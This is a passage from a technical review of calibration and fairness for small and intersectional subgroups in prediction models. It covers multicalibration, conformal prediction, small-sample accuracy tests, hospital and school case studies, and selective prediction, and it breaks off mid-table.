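Calibration is harder to achieve within many groups than overall when a model has to predict cases one after another. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that over T predictions, the lowest achievable worst-case error grows as about T^(2/3), even if the number of groups grows only as fast as the cube of log T. With ordinary calibration, the error can grow more slowly.

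### Weaker promises for smaller groups

The original definition applies the same tolerance to every group but excludes groups below the minimum size. Many later definitions include small groups and allow them larger errors. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) explains that this is because small groups seldom appear in a sample.

In the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, a group's average squared calibration error may be as large as α divided by the group's share of the population. With α at 0.0001, the limits for the invented patients are:

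| Group | Share of patients | Largest squared error allowed | Equivalent error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.0001 | 1 percentage point |
| Patients with A | 2% | 0.005 | 7 points |
| Patients with A and B | 0.04% | 0.25 | 50 points |

A model that predicts 19% for patients with a 40% risk easily meets this standard. Lowering α until this model fails would not help, because four outcomes are too few to show whether a model meets the stricter limit. So a claim that a model is multicalibrated gives little information about a rare combination unless it comes with the list of groups, their sizes and the error allowed in each.

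### MCGrad at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. The paper reports that engineers often struggled to decide which groups to protect, so MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself.

It does this by training decision trees on those features and on the model's current prediction. The trees find regions where outcomes differ from predictions and adjust the predictions there. Since a correction in one region can create errors in another, MCGrad repeats the process using the corrected predictions. It stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

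The researchers tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets with between 11,079 and 3.2 million records, starting each time from a logistic regression. They compared it with three other methods: isotonic regression, which corrects only overall calibration; HKRR, the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues; and DFMC, a tree-based method that also needs a list of groups. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error, both for a large set of groups that software generated by combining features and for a short list chosen by hand.

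| Method | Generated groups | Hand-picked groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC | 11.9% | 51% |
| HKRR | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad therefore had a large advantage on groups that nobody had named in advance, but it was only slightly ahead of DFMC on the hand-picked groups, which DFMC and HKRR had received as input.

However, this measure of error would miss the patients with A and B. It divides each group's calibration error by the error expected from chance, then takes the highest result. For four patients with a predicted risk of 19%, the chance error is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 4), or 19.6 percentage points, so an actual error of 21 points scores only 1.1. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 1.6 on average in a large group.

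MCGrad's default settings also prevent it from correcting such a small cell. Each region that a tree separates must contain at least 160 training cases, and this pair would reach that number only in a table of about 400,000 patients. The minimum is a sensible protection against noise, but it means MCGrad would adjust the predictions for these four patients only together with those for others.

In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction for overall calibration, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. These production results measure accuracy and calibration across all cases, so they show that the method is practical at scale but not how well it worked for small groups.

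### Predicting whether a language model is right

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to the language model Qwen3-8B on four question sets. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. After each response, the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True" as an initial confidence score.

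They then corrected the scores within two kinds of groups. For the first, software sorted each test's questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics. For the second, another language model read the written reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

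| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the overall correction. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by another 4.5% to 15.0%.

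Some topics still had large errors. On PopQA, the squared calibration error for the worst topic fell from 0.436 with the overall correction to 0.090 with the topic correction, which is still equivalent to an error of 30 percentage points. The evaluation also left out topics with less than 1% of the calibration data, including 3 of PopQA's 37.

The corrections can also fail on questions unlike those they were fitted on. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of PopQA questions correctly and 83% of MMLU questions. The topic and reasoning corrections fitted on PopQA gave a Brier score of 0.269 on MMLU, worse than no correction.

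None of these groups describes the person a question is about. A question about a patient with A and B would probably fall under a medical topic, where the scores could be right on average but wrong for unusual pairs. The reasoning groups could help if the model wrote that it was unsure how the two medicines interact. But if it confidently added up two familiar risks, its reasoning would look like the reasoning in many correct answers.

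### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, for an outcome such as the drop in blood pressure after treatment:

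1. Train any model on part of the data.
2. Use the model to predict the outcomes of n other patients, the calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. For a guarantee of 1 − α, sort the errors and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% guarantee, the margin is the 90th smallest error, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the interval is 6 to 18 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (the 99 calibration errors and their own). The chance that it is one of the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, although a worse model gives wider intervals.

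The guarantee applies to interval coverage averaged over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a 95% guarantee could hold even if every interval for patients under 25 were wrong, provided that enough intervals for older patients were right to keep the average at or above 95%.

This failure occurs in the invented table. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common way to measure error is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. The model predicts a 5% risk of a fall for the 9,604 patients with neither condition, and 95% of them do not fall, so about 91% of all patients have an error of 0.05. With a large calibration set, the cut-off for a 90% guarantee is therefore 0.05.

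For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, "no fall" has an error of 0.10 and "fall" has an error of 0.90. Both exceed the cut-off, so the set is empty. The same happens for a predicted risk of 19%. Interval coverage is 91% overall but zero among the 396 patients with A, B or both. Filling the empty sets with the more likely outcome, "no fall", would raise coverage to only 60% for the patients with both.

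### Why no method can guarantee every individual

An ideal method would guarantee 90% interval coverage for each patient separately. Barber and colleagues set out a proof, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that any method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient. The proof has these premises:

- The guarantee has to hold whatever the true relationship between traits and outcomes, without assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes.
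- The method has only a finite number of past cases.
- No exact combination of traits has a positive probability. This is true if the traits include a measurement, such as weight, that is so precise that no two people ever share a value.
- The outcome is a number with no upper or lower limit.

Under these premises, no past patient exactly matches the new one. Outcomes for people with exactly the new patient's traits could be very different from outcomes for people with similar traits, and the past data would look the same. The interval has to allow for that possibility, so it has to include almost any outcome.

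Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal of 90% interval coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, and proved that it is hardly easier to achieve. Because no two people have the same traits, some rule based on traits could pick out exactly the people with the most extreme outcomes. A method that makes no assumptions has to achieve 90% coverage in that group too.

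As a result, no method can do much better than raising the overall guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − αδ. Protecting every group as small as the patients with A and B would mean raising a 90% guarantee to 1 − 0.1 × 0.0004, or 99.996%. Split conformal prediction would need at least 24,999 calibration cases to give a finite interval at that level. If errors are normally distributed, the intervals would be about two and a half times as wide for everyone.

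If patients with similar traits have similar outcomes, a method can approach the right interval coverage for each patient as data accumulate. But that assumption is in doubt when a patient takes two medicines that may interfere with each other. Another option is to guarantee coverage only for groups chosen in advance, but then someone must decide which traits matter, as in the reference class problem.

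### How many cases one cell needs

The proof does not apply to a table of yes-or-no traits, where each cell has a positive probability. A developer can calibrate each cell separately using Mondrian conformal prediction. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that this method sets each group's cut-off using only that group's calibration cases, so the guarantee holds within each group.

The difficulty is the number of cases. For a 90% guarantee with four cases, the required position is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which rounds up to 5, but there are only four errors. No finite cut-off is then safe, so the set must contain every possible outcome. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the general rule that a group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. For the pair A and B, that means:

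| Guarantee | Calibration cases needed with both conditions | Calibration patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 22,500 |
| 95% | 19 | 47,500 |
| 99% | 99 | 247,500 |

These patients must be separate from those used to train the model. If a developer held back half of the 10,000 for calibration, only about two would have both conditions.

The reason for the 80% limit is simple. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among five, so there is a 20% chance that it is larger than all four errors on record. (The formula in *KMM-CP* omits the extra 1 in n + 1. With four cases it would use the largest error and achieve 80% on average, not the stated 90%.)

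Nine cases are enough for the guarantee to hold on average, but the actual coverage depends heavily on which nine they are. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that actual interval coverage often falls well below the stated level when calibration sets are small. With nine cases and a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the largest of the nine errors, and the chance that coverage falls below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 99 cases, that chance is under 1%.

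For yes-or-no outcomes, even a large cell may not produce a useful set. If the true risk of a fall is 40%, a set that leaves out either outcome will be wrong at least 40% of the time, so a 90% guarantee requires including both, however many patients the cell contains. The resulting set, "fall or no fall", is the same whether the risk is well measured at 40% or almost unknown. For such outcomes, an estimated risk with an interval is more informative than a conformal set.

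### Guarantees for chosen groups

Mondrian conformal prediction puts each person in only one group. Barber and colleagues propose a method for groups that overlap, as long as each group makes up at least a share δ of the population. Their method calculates a cut-off for every group and gives each person the largest one among their groups. If the cut-offs are 6 mmHg for everyone, 8 for patients with A and 10 for patients with B, a patient with both A and B gets an interval of plus or minus 10 mmHg.

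That interval satisfies the guarantee for everyone with A and for everyone with B, but not for patients with both, unless the developer includes that pair as a group. Doing so means lowering δ to 0.04%, and if the group has only a handful of calibration cases, the set would then usually have to include every outcome.

Protecting the worst group around a person can also make prediction sets unnecessarily large, and therefore less precise, especially when calibration cases are scarce (*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, 2026). Calculating the largest cut-off can be slow when the collection contains many groups.

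Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a more flexible method. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) explains that it requires interval coverage to meet a set of conditions on averages, rather than to be correct at every combination of traits. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which studies predictions for Alzheimer's disease, says the method can adjust coverage continuously as traits vary. The developer still has to choose the conditions, and the method may not correct for an interaction that none of them represents.

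Other methods calibrate on cases from similar people. Localized methods give more weight to cases that resemble the new patient, which avoids fixed groups but depends on how the developer measures similarity. Some methods learn the groups from the data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* warns that one of these, which recalibrates repeatedly with one case left out each time, can be slow and unreliable when groups are sparse.

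Cluster-conditional conformal prediction pools categories that have similar errors and sets one cut-off for each cluster. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes the method for image categories and other labels. A category with too few cases to join a cluster gets a cut-off based on all the calibration data. If this rule were applied to patients, those with A and B would get the same cut-off as under an ordinary conformal method, with a guarantee that holds only on average over everyone.

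## Measuring accuracy in small subgroups of patients and students

A model predicts which hospital patients will die. In one small group, ten patients die and the model had flagged eight of them, so its detection rate for the group (also called sensitivity) is 80%. The uncertainty around that rate is large. The Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating it, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

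Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. If the model detects 85% of deaths among everyone else, the true gap could be 36 percentage points, or there could be no gap. For 80 out of 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

Only people who had the outcome count towards n, so a fairly large group can still give a poor estimate of the detection rate. In the invented table, only two of the four patients with both A and B had a hospital stay. The interval would run from 34% to 100% for a model that flagged both stays, and from 0% to 66% for a model that missed both. Both intervals include 50%, so either result is compatible with a true detection rate of 50%.

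An evaluator needs about 36 true cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%. If 30% of patients with A and B have a hospital stay, that requires 120 such patients, and a test set of 300,000 to find them.

### Finer groups or coarser ones

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the dilemma that follows. Evaluators usually call a model fair if:

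|m(G) − m| < ε for every group G

Here m(G) is the model's accuracy in the group, m is its accuracy over everyone, and ε is a small tolerance. Measuring accuracy only in broad groups can hide how well the model does for people with rare combinations of traits. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) gives an example from data on 9,049 American criminal defendants, where predictions had larger errors for White people than for others overall, but smaller errors for White men than for other men.

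Dividing people by more traits soon leaves groups with few or no members. Himmelreich and colleagues count three yes-or-no traits, one trait with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which combine into 2,592 groups. In a group with one member, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so comparing it with the average is meaningless.

Some researchers allow larger gaps for small groups, as do some versions of multicalibration. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with the limit, ε. Himmelreich and colleagues object that when ε is 0.01, this rule gives no protection to groups that make up less than 1% of the population.

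The rule also gives developers a reason not to collect data. If accuracy is 15% in a group and 85% overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.014.)

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum accuracy in every group, say 70%, instead of equal accuracy. They offer two tests, both based on this interval:

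m(G) ± 1.64 × √(m(G)(1 − m(G))/n)

Under the optimist's test, a model fails only if the whole interval for some group lies below 70%, while under the pessimist's test it passes only if the whole interval for every group lies above 70%. For a group with 8 correct predictions out of 10, the formula gives an interval of 59% to 101%, which passes the first test but fails the second. With so few cases, the result depends on whether the test requires strong evidence to fail a model or to pass it.

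The optimist's test could discourage a developer from studying a group, because more data might reveal a failure. But in experiments on benchmark data sets, scores on both tests tended to rise as the researchers trained models on data from more people in the weakest group.

The formula itself is unreliable in the smallest groups. If a model is right about all four patients with A and B, the square root is zero, the interval shrinks to a single value, 100%, and the model passes even the pessimist's test. The Wilson interval for the same result is 51% to 100%.

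### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use different tests for large and small groups. They compare how often a model makes a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, for a group and for everyone else. This gives four counts: approvals and refusals inside the group, and approvals and refusals outside it. If all four are at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation:

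1. Treat every possible set of the four proportions as equally likely.
2. Update those probabilities using the actual counts.
3. Draw many sets of proportions from the result, and calculate the gap between the group and everyone else in each.
4. Take the middle 95% of these gaps. If that range excludes zero, conclude that the model treats the group differently.

The method also shows how much evidence a group would need:

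| Refusals in the whole population | Fewest refusals that show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 out of 10 |
| 40% | 8 out of 10 |
| 50% | 9 out of 10 |
| 90% | 35 out of 35 |

If everyone has a 90% chance of refusal, all 35 members of a group will be refused by chance 2.5% of the time. A test at the 2.5% significance level therefore could not detect a disadvantage in a smaller group, even if the model refused every member.

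The first step is an assumption that has the same effect as adding two imaginary people to the group, one approved and one refused. They would hardly change the estimate for a group of 1,000, but they would be a third of the evidence about a group of four.

Equal approval rates also don't mean equal accuracy, since a model can approve two groups equally often and make more mistakes about one of them. Ferrara and colleagues extend the method to detection rates, but a detection rate includes only people who had the outcome, which makes small groups even smaller.

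At the usual 5% level, tests on 2,592 groups would produce about 130 false alarms even if the model were equally accurate for every group. *meval*, a set of software tools for evaluating medical models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. For example, suppose a model detects 80% of cases elsewhere and a group has ten true cases. If that group were tested alone, the difference would be statistically significant if the model detected four cases or fewer, but with 2,592 groups it might be significant only if the model detected one or none.

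Their software also lets users set a minimum group size, which reduces the number of tests but leaves out the rarest combinations. Sutariya and Petersen warn against the alternative of looking at the results first and testing only the groups that seem unusual.

### Borrowing evidence from related groups

An evaluator can also estimate accuracy in a small group partly from larger groups that share some of its traits, which statisticians call borrowing strength. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) proposes using regression to evaluate models on groups defined by a combination of traits.

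A simple version works as follows. A model detects 80% of hospital stays among patients with neither condition, 70% among those with A only and 75% among those with B only. If these differences add, the rate for patients with both should be 65%. In a new test set, the model detects 8 of 10 stays among patients with both. The best estimate lies between 65% and 80%, and its position depends on how far combinations usually depart from the sum:

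| Standard deviation of departures | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 5 percentage points | 66% |
| 10 percentage points | 70% |
| 20 percentage points | 75% |

As with effective sample size, that standard deviation has to come from evidence about other combinations.

This is a serious weakness for rare combinations of traits. If a model misses an interaction between traits A and B, the borrowed evidence comes from patients for whom the model works, so it makes the accuracy estimate too high.

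### Correcting only the gaps that the data support

Developers can train a model to reduce gaps between groups, but in small groups many of the gaps are noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents a training method, SAFER, that mainly penalizes gaps too large for chance to explain. It measures unfairness as the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's 95% interval, or as zero if the interval contains zero. A 20-point gap therefore counts as 5 points if its interval runs from 5 to 35, but as zero if it runs from −5 to 45.

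Correcting gaps that are not statistically significant can make a model much worse. In one experiment, the training data had 500 loan applicants in 32 groups, an average of 16 per group, and almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. When the researchers removed the significance check and applied a strong penalty, the model's log loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the score a model would get by giving every applicant a 50% chance. With the check in place, log loss stayed near 0.53.

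The paper acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can fail the check and go uncorrected. This would usually happen with a group as small as the four patients with A and B.

### Thirty combinations in intensive care

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of traits directly. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays at a Boston hospital to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on another 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. They then retrained the network's final layers on equal numbers of patients from each of the 30 combinations of five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance.

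The combinations had between 9 and 817 test patients, with a median of 45.5. The median number of deaths was five, and 13 of the 30 combinations had fewer than five. These are some of the results, with Wilson intervals calculated from the paper's figures:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 33 (80%) | 66% to 90% |
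| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 74% to 99% |
| Black women, "Other" insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 12% to 77% |
| Hispanic men, Medicare | 27 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 25% to 84% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 (78%) | 69% to 85% |

The overall rate for Black patients could hide a large difference between the two groups of Black women. If the model detected deaths equally well in both, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But the paper lists 17 combinations with at least five deaths, which make 136 pairs, so a few differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Al Noman and colleagues caution that the 40% figure is imprecise.

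There is little evidence that detection differs among the larger groups. Detection rates ranged from 68% to 78% among the four White groups with more than 500 patients each. If the true rates were all equal, chance would produce differences at least this large more than half the time.

The evidence on false alarms is better because far more patients survive than die. Among survivors in the "Other" ethnic category, the model had wrongly predicted death for 37% of women and 34% of men on Medicare, and for 21% of women and 23% of men with "Other" insurance. Chance would produce a spread this wide only about 1.5% of the time. But the gap between types of insurance is similar for both sexes, so it may be a separate effect of insurance, or of age, since Medicare mainly covers older people. Finding an interaction requires comparing these rates with an additive baseline, which sums the separate effect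 of each trait, as in the audit of language models.

Comparisons can also change with the measure of accuracy. Al Noman and colleagues reweighted the training data, which reduced false alarms almost to zero but left typical detection rates of only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups. In Sutariya and Petersen's test on 1,757 chest X-rays, the rate at which a model correctly cleared healthy patients differed significantly by race, but its AUROC did not. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off for raising an alarm.

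Other hospital data suggest that correcting for combinations of traits can help on average. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) used records from two emergency departments. Compared with correcting for one trait at a time, correcting for combinations reduced calibration errors in subgroups by a further 5.7% to 11.1% and the rate of missed admissions by a further 4.5%.

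### When more data does not help

Collecting more records from a small group seems the obvious remedy, but Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that it often fails. They studied 12 American hospitals, each with more than 2,000 intensive-care records. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 patients and tested them on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and trained the models again. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data:

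| Group | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White patients | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other patients | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

In another experiment, they added only the patients from one racial group. Accuracy did not reliably improve more when the additions were larger or came from hospitals with more similar patients. It tended to improve when the new data brought the model's predicted rate of the outcome in a group closer to the true rate. But a developer needs outcome data from that group to check this, and such data is scarce for a rare combination of traits.

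Some of the variation may be noise in the tests. One hospital had 41 Black patients among 2,762, so a test set of 400 would include about six of them, and a single changed prediction would move their accuracy by 17 points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five rounds of testing, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In a second data set, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. The urgent records covered only 17 Black patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one additional wrong prediction.

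The study grouped patients by race alone, not by combinations of traits, but its results suggest a similar risk for the patients with A and B. A specialist clinic could supply 100 records of people with both conditions, but if its patients are sicker or receive different treatment, adding those records could make predictions worse for patients elsewhere.

### Predicting who will finish college

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to admit and whom to help. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a national survey of 15,244 students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They trained four common types of model to predict which of those who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after high school. Each model used 27 predictors, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 random divisions of the data into training and test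 sets. Overall accuracy was about 77%. One of the models, a random forest, made these errors:

| Group | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. In admissions, the errors in the first column could exclude capable Black and Hispanic applicants. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) point out in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that if a college uses the model to offer extra help, the errors in the second column could leave out White and Asian students who need it.

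The gaps varied more across the 30 divisions for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, partly because the survey included fewer Black and Hispanic students. Combining Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one group hid the differences between them. Some models, for example, were more biased against Black students than against Hispanic students. Four methods of correcting the models reduced some gaps, but none removed them all.

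Gándara and colleagues tested race alone, so their results don't show whether the models did worse for, say, Hispanic students from rural areas than the separate effects of the two traits would suggest.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has used a model since 2012 to predict which public school students will finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with their actual outcomes. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The model's AUROC was 0.80.

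The researchers also checked calibration by race, disability, sex and eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches. The model underestimated students' chances of graduating, more so for White students than for non-White students. Among students whose true graduation rate was 80%, it predicted about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would therefore reach White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. The order would be similarly unfair to students with disabilities and those from poorer families.

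These comparisons covered one trait at a time. The dataset was large enough to compare combinations of traits too, since a combination found in one student in a thousand would have had about 215 members.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools need individual predictions. They found that a model using only facts about schools and districts could choose students for help about as effectively, because students at the same school had similar chances of graduating whatever their recorded traits. If so, failing to recognize a rare combination of traits would seldom change who gets help in Wisconsin, though it could still affect what kind of help a student needs.

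### Few school studies test combinations

Alam (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance High School Dropout Prediction and Prevention*, studied models that predict who will leave school in ninth or tenth grade. Most of the models tended to discriminate by English proficiency, disability and economic disadvantage, three traits that often matter together. The thesis's abstract gives no group sizes and no separate results for students with two or all three traits.

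*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) measures gaps by gender and by disability, but treats the two traits separately. It includes bootstrap estimates of uncertainty, which it describes as rare in this kind of research.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that correcting for one trait at a time can't help students who are disadvantaged by several. Its main evidence is about one category, students whose gender is recorded as unknown. Among those who succeeded, one of the six corrections raised the share correctly predicted to succeed from 66.7% to 72.2%. Those percentages match 12 and 13 students out of 18, so the improvement could come from a single student.

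Few studies of students test combinations of traits directly. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) combines gender with international status in a data set on student dropout. It finds that the common practice of reducing several groups to two distorts the measured gaps most for this combination, making some look too large and others too small. *Intersectional Divergence* combines race with sex to study predictions of college grades for 20,802 students, but even its smallest group has 1,577 members, so none of its combinations is rare.

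Researchers can invent as many students as they need to test the feedback that language models write, but they need real students with known outcomes to test a dropout model. Suppose that 10% of students are learning English, 15% have a disability and 6% are gifted, and that these traits are independent. About 190 of the 215,000 students in Wisconsin would have all three. If 10% of them failed to graduate on time, researchers would have only about 19 students with which to measure the model's detection rate. If the model flagged 15 of the 19, its detection rate would be 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 91%.

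## Abstaining, and who is left without an answer

When a developer lets a model abstain, computer scientists call the result selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it with a model, h, that predicts an outcome for a person x, and a function, g, that scores the model's confidence in that prediction. The developer then chooses a threshold, τ:

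answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain

The answer rate is the share of cases that reach the threshold. The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually the error rate.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where mistakes are likely, from novel cases, which differ greatly from the training data. A patient whose 50% risk is estimated from 3,000 people with the same traits is ambiguous but not novel. The patient with conditions A and B can be novel without looking ambiguous. In the fall example, a model that adds log-odds gives this patient a 19% risk, so it is 81% confident that there will be no serious fall. Using effective sample size or a count of matching patients as g could catch such a case, but a popular choice is the model's own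 confidence.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing the threshold comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely outcome has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so abstaining is cheaper whenever p is below 1 − c. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in this form:

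| True risk of the event | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above 1 − c | Predict the event |
| Between c and 1 − c | Abstain |
| Below c | Predict no event |

If referring a patient is a quarter as bad as making a mistake, c is 0.25 and the rule is the same as the 75% cut-off in the first section. If c is above 0.5, the model should never abstain, because abstaining is then worse than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time.

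The rule only requires the model's risk estimate to be on the same side of the cut-off as the true risk. With c at 0.2, for example, the model should predict the event whether its risk is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice.

For the patient with A and B, suppose that the medicines interact and the true risk of a fall is 40%. Predicting "no fall" then has an expected loss of 0.40, which is more than c at 0.25, so the model should abstain. But the model estimates the risk at 19%, which is below c, so it answers.

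Under Chow's rule, uncertainty about the risk is not in itself a reason to abstain, because the expected cost depends only on the average of the plausible risks, weighted by their probabilities. The table has only four matching patients, but whether the model should answer also depends on how likely an interaction is. If a pharmacist thinks there is a 50% chance of an interaction that makes the risk 40% rather than 19%, the average is 29.5% and the model should abstain. If that chance is only 3%, the average is 19.6% and the model should answer.

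Rarity can still affect the decision through the penalty for abstaining, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows to vary by case. The penalty is low if a pharmacist can check the two medicines in a few minutes, and high if the patient has to wait months for a specialist.

### Two groups, one threshold

In another invented example, a model makes predictions for 9,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. Its developer then adds a confidence threshold.

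| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers everyone | 450 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 650 (6.5%) |
| People answered with the threshold | 7,650 (85%) | 400 (40%) | 8,050 (80.5%) |
| Errors among those answered | 153 (2%) | 60 (15%) | 213 (2.6%) |
| People without an answer | 1,350 | 600 | 1,950 |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the minority's error rate goes from 4 times the majority's to 7.5 times. The gap between the two rates narrows from 15 percentage points to 13, so the developer could truthfully report either a smaller disparity or a much larger one. Minority members are 10% of the people but 31% of those without an answer, and 460 of the 600 answers that the model withheld from them would have been right.

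### Why the gap widens

In 2021, Jones and colleagues reported that real models can behave this way. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary, abstention reliably raised average accuracy but could leave accuracy unchanged in some groups, or even reduce it.

Jones and colleagues' explanation depends on how confidence scores are distributed within a group. They give each prediction's confidence a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Their proof covers distributions of these signed scores that are symmetric and left-log-concave, a condition on shape that the normal curve satisfies. In these cases, raising the confidence threshold steadily improves accuracy in a group where the model is right more than half the time, and steadily worsens it where the model is wrong more than half the time.

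Normal curves with the same spread show the effect. In this calculation, the threshold is 0.6 standard deviations from zero for every group:

| Error rate if the model answers everyone | Answer rate with the threshold | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 11% |
| 60% | 56% | 65% |

The error rate in the middle row starts at 4 times the rate in the top row and ends at nearly 8 times, although both groups have the same threshold. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group when they used models trained to be about equally accurate across groups.

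Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. The photographs showed water birds and land birds, each against either water or land, so a water bird on land was an unusual combination of familiar parts. They compared two confidence scores, the margin (the best-matching label's lead over the runner-up) and the top score (the strength of the best match). For each score, they set a threshold so that the models answered for about 80% of the images and abstained on the rest.

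| Model | Answer-rate gap, margin | Answer-rate gap, top score | Error rate, margin | Error rate, top score |
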